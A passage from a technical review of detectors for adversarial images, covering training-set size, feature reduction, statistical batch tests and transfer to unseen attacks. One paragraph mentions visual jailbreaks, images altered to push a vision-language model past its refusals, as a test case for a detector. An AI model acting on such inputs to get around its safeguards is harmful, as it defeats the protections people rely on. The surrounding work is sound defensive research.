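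The supervised features came from an encoder with the same architecture and number of outputs, yet two pairs gave only 62.3% accuracy under the L∞ attack. The number of features therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The encoder also determines how clearly the attack shows up in the features.

Moayeri and Feizi also tried training the whole supervised network as a baseline, instead of just a final layer. With two L∞ pairs, this network learned almost nothing (52.2% accuracy). With fifty pairs it reached 92.2%, two points behind SimCat. Under the L2 attack, its accuracy fell from 74.1% to 66.5% as the number of pairs rose from 25 to 50, which they attributed to overfitting. On ImageNet, where the pictures resembled its pre-training data, it was less than a point behind SimCat at five examples per attack and about three points behind at 100. So the advantage of a frozen self-supervised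 embedding was large on house numbers and small on ordinary photographs.

### Twenty versions of one image

A designer short of data might take one photograph of a red truck and attack it twenty times from different random starting points. All twenty adversarial images will show the same red truck, so a detector that compares their average with the average benign image will associate redness and wheels with adversarial images.

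Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent examples that would give an equally precise average. Suppose that the features of any two versions of the same image have a correlation of r. The average of k versions then has a variance of (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, whereas k independent examples would give 1/k, so the k versions are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent examples. For twenty versions and r = 0.9, that is 1.1. Even with r = 0.5 it is only 1.9, and no number of further versions can raise it above 1/r. Since an attack with a small budget leaves most of the picture as it was, r is likely to be high for any features that describe the picture's content.

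Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 100,000 times around each of five images, which was a sensible way to study the attack. As training data for a detector, however, those 500,000 runs would cover only five images.

Subtracting the source image from each version helps because it removes the truck and leaves the effect of the attack. The relevant r is then the correlation between the effects of different runs, which may also be high, since every run follows the gradients of the same classifier on the same picture. Running different attacks on the picture makes the effects more varied, but they still come from one source image.

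Cropping and flipping the training images, a common way to enlarge a small dataset, also produces dependent copies. Moayeri and Feizi found that this improved SimCat when there were extremely few examples and made only a modest difference otherwise. Someone who controls the attack program would make better use of the same computing time by attacking twenty different photographs.

### Detectors trained on thousands of images

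Other experiments on training-set size begin at about the largest size in SimCat's curves. In *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022) trained a three-layer network that takes pixels as input and has about 5,900 weights. They trained each layer to give attacked images a higher "energy", the average size of the layer's outputs, than benign ones. They fixed each layer before training the next, and the separation increased with each layer.

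One study trained a detector on random subsets containing 10%, 40% and 60% of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and compared the results with training on the full set. The test attacks came from a different network than the training attacks. Training on 40% of the data gave an AUC comparable to training on all of it, but training on 10% gave a high AUC for only some attacks.

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the smallest subset, 10%, held about 5,000 benign images and as many attacked ones, a hundred times as many as SimCat's largest SVHN training set. The 40% subset held about 20,000 of each. A year later, *RobustEdge* (2023) described the same experiment with the same outcome on TinyImageNet, where 10% is about 10,000 images.

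Both papers give Gaussian noise as their example of an attack for which 10% sufficed. The noise is random, does not depend on the classifier, and is easy to recognise. In their main CIFAR-100 tests, Moitra and colleagues got an AUC of 0.98 for Gaussian noise, compared with 0.75 to 0.79 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The result agrees with the model, in which a large shift takes few examples to learn.

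Their experiment shows that the returns from extra data diminish somewhere below 20,000 images per class for a network that learns its features from pixels. It doesn't establish a minimum number of examples for detectors in general. SimCat was right 94.2% of the time after training on fifty pairs, although on a different dataset and by a different measure.

The number of examples needed also depends on whether one counts them per attack or across all attacks. *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a test that kept the total at 5,000 adversarial training images, divided equally among a growing number of attacks. With fifteen attacks, the detector had only 333 examples of each but performed about as well as it had with fewer attacks. If the attacks leave similar traces, examples of one also help the detector recognise the others.

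### Detectors built on newer encoders

Most recent detectors of this kind use CLIP, an encoder trained on 400 million captioned pictures to give a picture and a matching text similar embeddings. A curve like SimCat's is hard to find for the encoders of 2025 and 2026, and the published results instead give single points at opposite ends of the range.

At the upper end, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, trained a detector on 1,999 unmodified photographs of faces and 8,000 attacked ones, 1,000 for each of eight attacks. They kept CLIP frozen and trained an adapter that adjusts the image embedding and a few artificial "words" that replace a written prompt, which together have only about 590,000 trainable parameters. The detector's accuracy was about 99.8% or higher for every attack.

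The artificial words alone, with only 12,000 adjustable numbers, already reached about 99.5%. Because that left so little room for improvement, far fewer than 8,000 attacked faces would probably have been enough, but Zhang and colleagues tested only one training-set size for this comparison. A ResNet-18 network with 11 million adjustable weights reached 97.9% against FGSM.

Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) fit the detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* without any adversarial examples. They wrote ten descriptions of damaged pictures, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and measured how similar an image's embedding is to that of each description. They then found the direction along which the ten similarities vary most across 200 clean images. A new image's score is its position along that direction.

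On TinyImageNet, with attacks on the DeiT-Small classifier, the detector's AUC was above 0.97 for FGSM, PGD and three others, but only 0.77 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.79 for DeepFool. Krakover and colleagues noticed that the perturbations from those two attacks follow the edges of objects, while the others look more like noise, which CLIP is sensitive to.

Labels might have helped with the harder attacks. Against Carlini–Wagner, a Mahalanobis detector tuned separately to each attack scored 0.75 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, while the detector without labels scored 0.63. But on the study's other three classifiers, the detector without labels scored higher.

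The phrase "no adversarial examples" also applies only to fitting the detector. Krakover and colleagues chose the ten descriptions by how well they worked on a validation set, and found that the obvious phrase "A noisy image" was useless. They used adversarial images again to decide how to combine the ten similarities. They used labelled examples to design the detector rather than to fit its weights, which makes the examples harder to count.

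*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* also compares each image with a collection of general text prompts, but sorts the prompts into seven categories and computes statistics for each, such as the average and spread of the similarities. It also measures how far the similarities depart from those of clean images, much as the Mahalanobis detector does. Only the small neural network that takes these statistics as input is trained with adversarial labels. By the formula, a detector trained on so few features should need fewer labelled attacks than one trained on a full embedding, as long as the statistics preserve the traces of the attack.

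### Testing a batch instead of a single input

Grosse and colleagues tried a statistical test before they added an extra class to their classifier. The test compares a batch of new inputs with benign ones, so it needs no labelled adversarial examples.

The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions. Given one batch x₁, …, xₙ and another y₁, …, yₘ, it is

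MMD = max over f in F of [ (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ f(yⱼ) ]

F is a set of functions that each turn an input into a number, and the maximum selects the function whose average differs most between the batches. The set has to be limited, because otherwise some function could always separate two finite batches perfectly. If F contains only projections onto vectors of length 1, the MMD is the distance between the two batch averages, which is the length of w in the model above. Grosse and colleagues used a richer set, defined by a Gaussian kernel, that can also detect differences in spread and shape.

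Two benign batches also differ a little by chance. To find out how much, the test draws 10,000 random resamples from the data and computes the MMD for each. It reports a difference if the observed value would arise less than 5% of the time between batches from the same distribution. Grosse and colleagues called an attack "confidently detected" at a given batch size if all 200 repetitions of the test reported one. The smallest batch sizes among those they tried were:

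| | FGSM | JSMA | Attack on a linear SVM | Attack on a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50 | 100 | 10 | Never |
| Android apps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Medical data with five features | 50 | 10 | Not tested | 50 |

The distances explain most of the results in the MNIST row. The MMD between the training digits and unaltered test digits was 131. FGSM raised it to 214, and JSMA, which changes about 20 pixels, raised it to 138. The decision-tree attack, which changes about one pixel, left it at 131.

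Grosse and colleagues reduced the batch size by comparing the suspicious inputs only with training examples of the class that the classifier had assigned to them. Detecting JSMA on MNIST then took 50 inputs instead of 100, and the decision-tree attack became detectable, also with 50. An attacked 3 that the classifier labels as an 8 may look like a plausible digit, but it is unusual compared with other 8s.

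The test loses power when batches are smaller or only a few of their inputs are adversarial. In the Gaussian model, again with 2,048 features and Δ = 2, a test based on the distance between the two averages, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would catch about 91% of batches of 100 adversarial inputs but only about 9% of batches of ten. A detector trained on the same 100 adversarial inputs and 100 benign ones would classify a single new input correctly only 62% of the time.

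## How does the number of features affect detection?

Designers reduce the number of features given to either the detector or the classifier it protects. Giving the detector fewer features changes how many labelled attacks it needs and how clearly it can pick up the traces of an attack. Giving the classifier fewer features changes how far an attacker must move an input to fool it. Papers on both call their subject dimensionality reduction, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

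### Ten features or fifty

The Gaussian model in the previous section gave

accuracy ≈ Φ( Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 2d/n)) )

Removing a feature shrinks the noise term 2d/n. It may also lower Δ, the distance the attack moves the features, because Δ² is the sum of the squared shifts in the individual features.

Suppose that fifty features together give Δ = 2, and that the ten the attack moves most give Δ = 1.6 by themselves. The formula gives these accuracies:

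| Features | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 500 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fifty (Δ = 2) | 66% | 79% | 84% | 84% |
| The best ten (Δ = 1.6) | 69% | 77% | 79% | 79% |

The smaller feature set performs better with five examples of each class, the two sets perform equally well with about 23, and the larger set performs better with fifty. The forty additional features in the larger set contribute 36% of Δ² but 80% of the noise term, so they help only when there are enough examples to average out the noise.

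When examples are very scarce, the number inside Φ is proportional to Δ²/√d. Using five times as many features therefore increases that number only if it multiplies Δ² by more than √5, or about 2.2, and here it multiplies Δ² by only 1.6. Dropping features helps most if the attack does not shift them. If it did not shift the other forty at all, the ten would keep the full Δ of 2, and five examples would give 76%.

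### Choosing the ten from the same few labels

The 69% in the table is for a designer who knows which ten features are best. A designer with only five examples of each class has to choose features by estimating how far the attack shifts each one, and each estimate has a standard error of √(2/5), or 0.63. Suppose the attack shifts each of the best ten features by 0.51 and each of the others by 0.19, which gives the Δ values above. The standard error is then about twice the 0.32 difference between the two shifts.

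If the designer keeps the ten features with the largest estimated shifts, about three of them will be among the true best ten, compared with two if the designer chose at random. The detector's accuracy is then about 63%, lower than with all fifty features.

Most of the chosen features are weak and were chosen because chance inflated their estimates. The detector also uses these inflated estimates as weights, so it relies heavily on features that carry little information. Detection would suffer less if one or two features accounted for nearly all of the shift, since they would stand out even in a small sample.

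To avoid this, a designer can choose the features using other data, such as thousands of examples of an older attack, and save the few examples of the new attack for fitting the weights. That works if the new attack changes the same features as the old one. Alternatively, the designer can choose features on theoretical grounds, as with local intrinsic dimensionality and the Mahalanobis score.

### Other ways to lower the dimension

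A detector's effective dimension is roughly the number of uncorrelated features that would produce the same estimation noise. A designer can lower it without selecting individual features.

| Method | What it does | Are adversarial labels needed? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature selection | Keeps some features and discards the rest | Usually, to rank the features | Lucky features get in when labels are few |
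| Principal components | Replaces the features with directions chosen by how much benign images vary along them | No | The attack may lie in the discarded directions |
| Random projection | Replaces the features with a smaller number of random mixtures | No | Most of the shift disappears with the discarded dimensions |
| Regularisation | Keeps every feature but penalises large weights | Only those that train the detector | The penalty may suppress the directions that matter |
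| Frozen embedding | Takes features from a network trained on other pictures | No | The network may have learned to ignore small perturbations |

Random projection is a poor choice if the only aim is to reduce noise. Projecting fifty features onto ten random directions keeps a fifth of Δ² on average. With five examples of each class, accuracy in the model falls from 66% to 57%.

Regularisation lowers the effective dimension gradually. In linear regression with a penalty of strength λ on the squared weights, a direction along which the data have variance s counts as s/(s + λ) of a feature. Suppose ten directions have a variance of 10, forty have a variance of 0.1, and λ is 1. The fifty directions then count as about 13 features. The penalty most reduces the contribution of directions with little variance, and Li and Li found that adversarial images stood out most in these directions in VGG-16.

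A frozen embedding may have a low effective dimension already, as SimCat's seemed to.

### First or last principal components?

Designers who use principal components usually keep the first few. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) tested the first 32 components on CIFAR-10 with two types of detector trained only on benign images. Over eight attacks, the AUC was 0.50 for one type and 0.42 for the other, so neither did better than chance.

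Their own method keeps the last components. Let λ now be the variance of benign images along some direction, and δ the perturbation. If the perturbation is independent of the image, it can add at most ‖δ‖² to the variance along that direction, so

variance of adversarial images / variance of benign images ≤ 1 + ‖δ‖²/λ

The limit is highest where λ is smallest, which is in the last components.

Cheng and colleagues combined these components with 13 numbers that measure how sharply the classifier's loss curves around the image, at the input and at several layers. They then varied the number of components and measured the AUC over all eight attacks:

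| Last components used | 0 | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on CIFAR-10 | 0.860 | 0.923 | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.949 |

Four components gave most of the improvement, and doubling the number of components from 32 to 64 added nothing. The gains from curvature features levelled off even sooner. One feature raised the AUC from 0.885 to 0.936, and the other twelve together added only 0.013.

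The plateau at 32 components suggests that the next 32 hold little further information about these attacks. It doesn't show how many labelled attacks a detector needs, because this detector isn't fitted to adversarial labels. Labelled attacks still influenced its design, as they did for Krakover and colleagues' detector, because Cheng and colleagues chose 32 components based on these scores.

Carlini and Wagner had earlier reached a less favourable conclusion about the last components. They reproduced a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel that relies on these components, and found that it worked on MNIST because of how the dataset was made. The digits sit in the middle of a black square, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last 74 of the 784 components mostly describe that border. The detector picks up the small positive values that attacks put there. On CIFAR-10, which has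 no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and normal images.

The strength of the attacks may explain why the two studies disagree about CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of only 0.169 to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network. By the inequality above, a perturbation six times as large can raise the variance by 36 times as much.

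Carlini and Wagner also tested Li and Li's detector, which uses principal components too, against their own stronger attack. The detector's first stage caught 62% of adversarial images on MNIST with a 37% false-alarm rate, and 56% on CIFAR-10 with a 40% false-alarm rate. Li and Li had worried that an attacker could remove the traces from the last components. Carlini and Wagner showed that this was possible by making adversarial digits that differed from the originals only in the leading components. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector missed these digits.

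### Two numbers per image

A detector can work with very few features if each requires a lot of computation. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) described each image with two numbers. They applied principal component analysis to the rows of a single image instead of to a whole dataset, which gives 224 components for an ImageNet photograph 224 pixels high.

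They then removed components one at a time, starting with the least important, and ran the image rebuilt from the rest through the classifier until the predicted class changed. The detector's two features are the number of components and the classifier's confidence at that point.

Jere and colleagues tested three attacks on three networks, using 128 benign and 100 adversarial images for each combination. A detector using 200 small decision trees was 94.81% accurate on the combination it was trained on and had an average detection rate of 93.36% across combinations. With so few images, a difference of one or two points between such figures means little. The detector may have to run the protected classifier up to 224 times per image.

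A learned map can also reduce thousands of activations to two or three numbers. Crecchi, Bacciu and Biggio (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction*, used t-SNE, which makes a low-dimensional map where similar points stay close together. They made a map for each class at several layers of a small network and measured how densely benign examples surrounded each new input.

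On MNIST, a map learned from benign digits alone did not separate benign from adversarial digits. Adding adversarial digits to the map's training data made the two groups form distinct clusters, so the reduction itself had used the labels. Calling this a two-feature detector would understate how much it learned from adversarial examples, because the formula's d counts only features that the designer fixed before looking at the labels.

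### Random subspaces

Besides reducing noise, random projection can be used to check how consistently an image is matched to one class. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2020), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, projected the 512 activations just before a classifier's output into several random subspaces. In each subspace, they found the class whose average benign image was nearest to the input. A benign image should be nearest to the same class almost every time. If too few of the projections agree, the detector flags the image.

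They needed only benign images to compute the class averages, about 400 for CIFAR-10. With eight projections, the AUC against the Carlini–Wagner attack varied with the number of dimensions in each:

| Dimensions per projection | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.928 | 0.954 | 0.945 | 0.931 | 0.873 |
| SVHN | 0.959 | 0.952 | 0.922 | 0.848 | 0.783 |

More dimensions made the detector worse because large random projections tend to agree with one another, even about an attacked image, and not because labels were scarce. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a random projection with enough dimensions roughly preserves the distances between points, so large projections all resemble the original space and one another. Small projections distort the distances enough to expose an image that lies between two classes. Projections that are too small lose information, as the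 CIFAR-10 figures for eight dimensions suggest.

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of 16-dimensional projections from two to 32 raised the AUC from 0.764 to 0.970. The method was much weaker on mini-ImageNet, which has larger and more varied images. With 32 projections and averages computed from 2,000 benign images, its AUC there was between 0.744 and 0.790 for the five attacks that use the classifier's gradients.

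### FeatureLens and its 51 features

The most recent design with a short list of features is by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*. They compute 51 numbers directly from the image, without access to the protected classifier:

- Nine frequency features come from a Fourier transform, which splits the image into coarse and fine patterns. They include the share of energy in the low, middle and high bands, and statistics of the spectrum's shape, such as its entropy.
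- Thirty-nine gradient features describe how brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. Three summarise the size of the changes, and the other 36 form a histogram of their directions.
- Two features measure edges and texture.
- One feature measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images, using the maximum mean discrepancy.

Yang and colleagues fed these features to three kinds of small classifier: a support vector machine with a curved boundary, a neural network with layers of 64 and 32 units, and XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees. For each attack they had 3,000 adversarial and 3,000 normal images. One of the attack sets was DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. When the training and test attacks were the same, accuracy in per cent was:

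| | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.80 | 98.10 | 98.40 | 98.16 |
| Neural network | 99.60 | 99.40 | 99.50 | 99.62 |
| XGBoost | 99.75 | 99.85 | 99.70 | 99.50 |

The scores were mostly lower, but still high, on attacks missing from the training data. These are excellent results for features that a person can interpret. The neural network has only 51 inputs, but it still has about 5,400 weights to fit, and Yang and colleagues trained it on thousands of images. They describe the division of those images inconsistently, as 60% for training in one place and as an even three-way split in another. They did not test smaller training sets, so their results don't show that the detector can learn from few examples.

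Yang and colleagues ranked the 51 features by how much they contributed to the detector's decisions, then dropped the 14 that seemed to matter least. When they tested the detector with the remaining 37 features on a mixture of all four attacks, its performance fell by about 5%.

Using fewer features did not help because the noise term in the formula, 2d/n, was already small. With 51 features and 1,800 training images of each class (60% of 3,000), it is about 0.06, compared with a Δ² of about 17 implied by an accuracy of 98%. Removing features could hardly reduce the noise, so it could only discard information. Importance rankings can also mislead when features overlap, since the importance of one useful signal may be split among several related features, making them all seem dispensable.

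FeatureLens was about equally accurate across the attacks, which is surprising because the Carlini–Wagner attack makes much smaller changes than FGSM and is usually harder to detect. The CLIP-based detector in the previous section, for example, did worse on it. A rival method that uses the classifier's internal activations also had even scores, between 98.1% and 98.9% on the same four attacks. Either both methods are unusually sensitive or something made these test images easy to tell apart.

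Image processing is one possible cause. Resizing a photograph and saving it as a JPEG both change its fine detail, which many of the 51 features measure. If the clean images went through different steps from the adversarial ones, a detector could score highly by recognising the processing. Yang and colleagues do not state in the main text whether both groups were resized and compressed in the same way. To check, one could put clean images through every step used for the adversarial ones except the attack and count how many the detector flags.

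Yang and colleagues also offer a proof that attacked images are linearly separable from clean ones. The proof constructs a flat boundary between one image and its attacked copy, but any two distinct points can be separated this way. The weights depend on the pair, whereas a detector needs a single set of weights that works for every image. The support for FeatureLens therefore comes from the experiments.

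### Fewer inputs for the protected classifier

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether reducing the classifier's own features makes it easier to evade. Biggio and colleagues (2014) and Fei Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that feature selection made evasion easier because an attacker had to make fewer changes. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, argued that those studies had used the wrong measure.

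To see how the disagreement arises, suppose a classifier uses 100 features, each between 0 and 1, and an attacker must change them by a total of 5 to fool it. After feature selection, the classifier uses only four features, and a total change of 1 is enough. The attack is now five times easier judged by total change, but five times harder by Bao and colleagues' measure, the average change per feature, which has risen from 0.05 to 0.25.

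The normalized measure is the smallest successful change divided by f^(1/p), where f is the number of features and p identifies the norm. The divisor is the largest possible change when every feature lies between 0 and 1, so the result is the fraction of that maximum that the attacker needs. The divisor is f for the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, and √f for L2. For L∞ it is 1, so normalizing leaves the value unchanged.

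Bao and colleagues trained logistic regression classifiers with the lasso, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights that removes less useful features during training. When they reduced the features from 784 pixels to 10 in a task of telling handwritten 7s from 9s, the total L1 change needed for an adversarial example fell to a third, and the L2 change also fell. After normalisation, the required change rose by factors of 4 for L1, 7 for L2 and 10 for L∞. The two L1 figures are inconsistent, because dividing by the number of features would turn a threefold fall into a 26-fold rise, but the normalised L1 change rises in either case.

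Bao and colleagues attribute the benefit of using fewer features to reduced overfitting. In a small simulation with ten points per class, they trained a classifier on one useful feature and one of pure noise. The classifier's boundary tilted to fit the noise, leaving a region between the learned and true boundaries that an attacker could exploit. Without the noise feature, the learned boundary was much closer to the true one.

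The appropriate measure depends on what limits the attacker. The total change matters to a spammer who loses something with every altered word. The normalised measure makes more sense if a monitor looks only at the selected features, where a large proportional change would be conspicuous. Neither measures how visible an attack on a picture is. Someone looking at a digit sees all 784 pixels, so a change to ten of them may look minor even if it is large for those ten.

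Feature selection also reduced accuracy. Bao and colleagues averaged the normalised distances for the three norms into a security score. On the digits, ten features gave about five times the score of the full set, but accuracy was about 4.5% lower. On ransomware, the score rose about 3.5 times and accuracy fell by about 6%. On malicious PDF files, accuracy fell by only 0.3%, but the score also rose much less.

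### A comparison that avoids the dispute

Researchers can compare classifiers with different numbers of internal features without normalising anything, as long as every attack starts from the same full image. Carlini and Wagner did this when they tested a defence by Bhagoji and colleagues, which reduces an MNIST digit to its leading principal components before classifying it. They trained 26 fully connected networks on between 9 and 784 components and measured how much, on average, an attacker had to change the original image.

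The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool. Fooling it took a change nearly three times as large as for the network with all 784, which seems to support Bao and colleagues. But almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool, and it was more accurate, at 99.5% compared with about 97%.

The fully connected design might have explained the earlier result, so Carlini and Wagner also tested a convolutional network. They projected each digit onto its leading components, converted it back into an image, and trained the network on these simplified images. It was no more robust than one trained on the originals. Reducing the dimension had helped only the weaker, fully connected type of network. Bao and colleagues tested only linear classifiers, so their gains may not carry over to convolutional networks either.

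### Do fewer classifier features make attacks easier to detect?

Bao and colleagues also claimed that attacks on a classifier with fewer features are easier to detect, which would connect the two questions. They measured the maximum mean discrepancy between adversarial and clean digits, and compared it with the discrepancy between two sets of clean digits. The first was 10 to 100 times as large as the second at every number of features. As they removed features, both discrepancies grew at about the same exponential rate, so the difference between them also grew, and they concluded from this that detection had become easier.

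The test's threshold depends on how much clean batches differ from each other, so an attack with a larger discrepancy is not necessarily easier to detect. If the clean discrepancy and the attack's discrepancy both grow tenfold, the threshold also grows about tenfold, and the attack is no easier to catch. The ratio of the attack's discrepancy to the clean discrepancy is a better guide, and it stayed roughly constant.

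The growth may come partly from how Bao and colleagues measured similarity. They used

K(x, z) = x·z / (‖x‖₁ ‖z‖₁)

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x. If all f features are about equally large, K is about 1/f. Going from 784 features to 10 would then multiply every similarity, and every discrepancy computed from them, by about 78, with no change in how distinct the attacks are. Real digits contain many zeros, so the actual factor will differ, but discrepancies measured with different numbers of features are not on a common scale.

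A fairer comparison would set the false-alarm rate to 5% separately for each number of features, using random resamples of the data as Grosse and colleagues did, and then compare how many attacked batches the test detects. Such a test can also fail when it uses every feature. When Carlini and Wagner tried it on their own attack, it did not detect a set of 100 adversarial MNIST digits, and on CIFAR-10 it did not detect the attack even with all 10,000 test images.

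## Does a detector recognise attacks it was not trained on?

A detector can often recognise an attack it was not trained on, but it may miss one that makes smaller changes or leaves different traces. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an early detector that was trained on FGSM and basic iterative attacks with one perturbation budget and could not detect the same attacks with another budget, especially a smaller one.

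Metzen and colleagues, who used a similar design, reported better transfer. They trained each detector on a single attack and found that it also recognised similar and weaker ones. On ImageNet, a detector trained with a larger budget recognised one small-budget attack better than a detector trained on that attack. A smaller budget makes detection harder but does not always prevent it.

### Why transfer can fail

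A detector learns whatever separates the benign and adversarial images in its training set, which may include details specific to one attack. FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε. The basic iterative method, as Metzen and colleagues ran it, takes ten steps of one brightness level each, so some pixels end up further from their original values than others. A detector trained only on FGSM could learn to detect changes of one size, which would help little against the basic iterative method.

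The Gaussian model from earlier sections can show what happens when the attack changes. Suppose that the detector has learned the direction of the training attack's shift exactly, and flags any input that lies more than Δ/2 from the benign average along it. A new attack shifts the features by some other distance in some other direction, and only the part of its shift that lies along the learned direction, s, affects the score. Then

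detection rate = Φ(s − Δ/2)  and  AUC = Φ(s/√2)

The false-alarm rate is Φ(−Δ/2) whatever the new attack does. With Δ = 4 it is 2.3%, and the other figures are as follows, if the shift grows in proportion to the budget:

| Attack at test time | s | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training attack | 4 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Same attack, twice the budget | 8 | Almost 100% | Almost 1 |
| Same attack, half the budget | 2 | 50% | 0.921 |
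| Same attack, a quarter of the budget | 1 | 16% | 0.760 |
| Another attack, at right angles to the first | 0 | 2% | 0.500 |

In this model, the detector transfers easily to attacks with larger budgets but quickly fails as the budget shrinks. Part of the failure comes from the threshold. At half the budget, attacked images still tend to score higher than benign ones, but half of the attacked images fall below the threshold that suited the larger shift. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch 84% of them but raise the false-alarm rate to 16%. No threshold helps against the attack at right angles, because its images get the same scores as benign ones.

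Yang and colleagues tested FeatureLens, their detector with 51 features, on visual jailbreaks, which are images altered to make a vision-language model comply with requests it should refuse. Accuracy rose with the amount the attack could change each pixel, from 86.8% at a limit of 16/255 to 92.4% at 32/255, 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. The detector may have been trained on some of the jailbreak images, because they were divided into training and test sets, although the paper presents this as a test on a new kind of attack.

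### Many examples of one attack or a few of several?

Different attacks may share some traces and differ in others. Suppose every attack shifts the features by a distance of 2 in a common direction, and by another 2 in a direction of its own. A detector trained on one attack learns a mixture of the two directions, and its AUC on a new attack is 0.84. More examples of the same attack cannot improve this, because the detector would only learn the same mixture more precisely. If the detector learns from seven attacks, their individual shifts partly cancel in the average, and the AUC rises to 0.91. No number of attacks can raise it above 0.92.

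Moayeri and Feizi compared training on one attack with training on several, using eight attacks on ImageNet photographs and SimCat, their linear detector on a frozen embedding. Detectors trained on 100 examples of a single attack averaged 64.7% accuracy on the other seven. Detectors trained on five examples of each of seven attacks, 35 in all, reached 66.5% on the eighth. With twenty examples of each, accuracy was 71.1%.

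The 1.8-point advantage of the 35 varied examples is small for tests on about 200 images per attack, but they were at least as useful as almost three times as many examples of one kind. The larger gain with twenty of each comes partly from quantity, since seven times twenty is 140. The accuracy on each attack left out of training, in per cent, was:

| Attack left out of training | Five examples of each of the others | Twenty of each |
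|---|---|---|
| PGD with an L2 budget | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| PGD with an L∞ budget | 70.7 | 76.6 |
| PPGD (budget set by a network's measure of visible change) | 65.6 | 69.0 |
| LPA (same kind of budget) | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 51.5 | 51.1 |
| ReColor (changes colours) | 71.4 | 74.6 |
| StAdv (bends the image) | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| JPEG (changes the image's frequency components) | 69.9 | 79.4 |

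When trained on five examples of each of the eight attacks, SimCat was right 68.5% of the time, so leaving the test attack out of training lowered its accuracy by only about two points on average.

The exception is Carlini–Wagner, which the detectors trained on the other seven attacks recognised no better than chance. Quadrupling the number of examples made no difference. Moayeri and Feizi used the largest budgets available for the other attacks, so the threshold may have been too high for subtler changes. The Carlini–Wagner shift may also have had little in common with the others. Accuracy at one threshold is not enough to distinguish these explanations, and Moayeri and Feizi do not report the AUC. They also made the Carlini–Wagner images from a separate set of photographs, which may have affected the scores.

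Transfer can also work in one direction only. A detector trained on 100 JPEG attacks was right 50.2% of the time on the other seven attack types, but detectors trained on those seven recognised JPEG attacks well. Choosing LPA, PGD with an L2 budget, or PPGD as the training attack made little difference to average accuracy (69.2%, 68.8% and 68.5%), although Moayeri and Feizi report that PPGD and LPA were the best attacks to train on.

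### When the ranking transfers but the threshold does not

A detector can score a new attack's images higher than clean ones and still fail to flag them. Suppose two clean images score 0.1 and 0.2, two images from a new attack score 0.3 and 0.4, and the detector flags only scores above 0.5. The AUC is 1 because every attacked image scores higher than every clean one, but the detector flags nothing, so its accuracy is 50%.

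Yang and colleagues found a milder case of this when they trained FeatureLens on one attack and tested it on another. The table gives the results for detectors trained on Carlini–Wagner images and tested on PGD and DAmageNet.

| Classifier used in FeatureLens | Accuracy on PGD | AUC on PGD | Accuracy on DAmageNet | AUC on DAmageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 98.4% | 0.987 | 88.8% | 0.980 |
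| Neural network | 99.3% | 0.999 | 86.2% | 0.992 |
| XGBoost | 99.4% | 0.999 | 89.8% | 0.993 |

The neural network's accuracy was 13 points lower on DAmageNet than on PGD, but its AUC was less than 0.01 lower. In the Gaussian model, an AUC of 0.992 allows about 96% accuracy with the best threshold, so most of the errors come from a badly placed threshold. If the network still flagged only about 0.5% of clean images, as its 99.5% accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images suggests, it detected about 73% of the DAmageNet images. The errors could also include false alarms if the clean photographs in the DAmageNet test scored higher than those in the training set.

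Other detectors also become worse at ranking adversarial inputs above clean ones. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that compares patterns of active and inactive units inside the protected classifier. Its AUC was about 0.99 when the training and test attacks matched. When they differed, its average AUC fell to between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on the training attack, so a new threshold would not restore its original performance. Its accuracy on the unfamiliar attacks was about 85%.

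An operator can set a detector's threshold without examples of the new attack by scoring many clean images and choosing the value that flags, say, 1% of them. This keeps the false-alarm rate near that level as long as the clean images stay similar, but the operator still does not know how many attacks will get through. Measuring that requires labelled examples of the new attack, which the operator can also use to retrain the detector.

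### Training on benign images alone

A detector can learn only from benign images and flag anything unusual, so it has no particular attack to overfit to. But it must detect changes in every direction, including many that no attack uses, which makes it less sensitive to any one attack.

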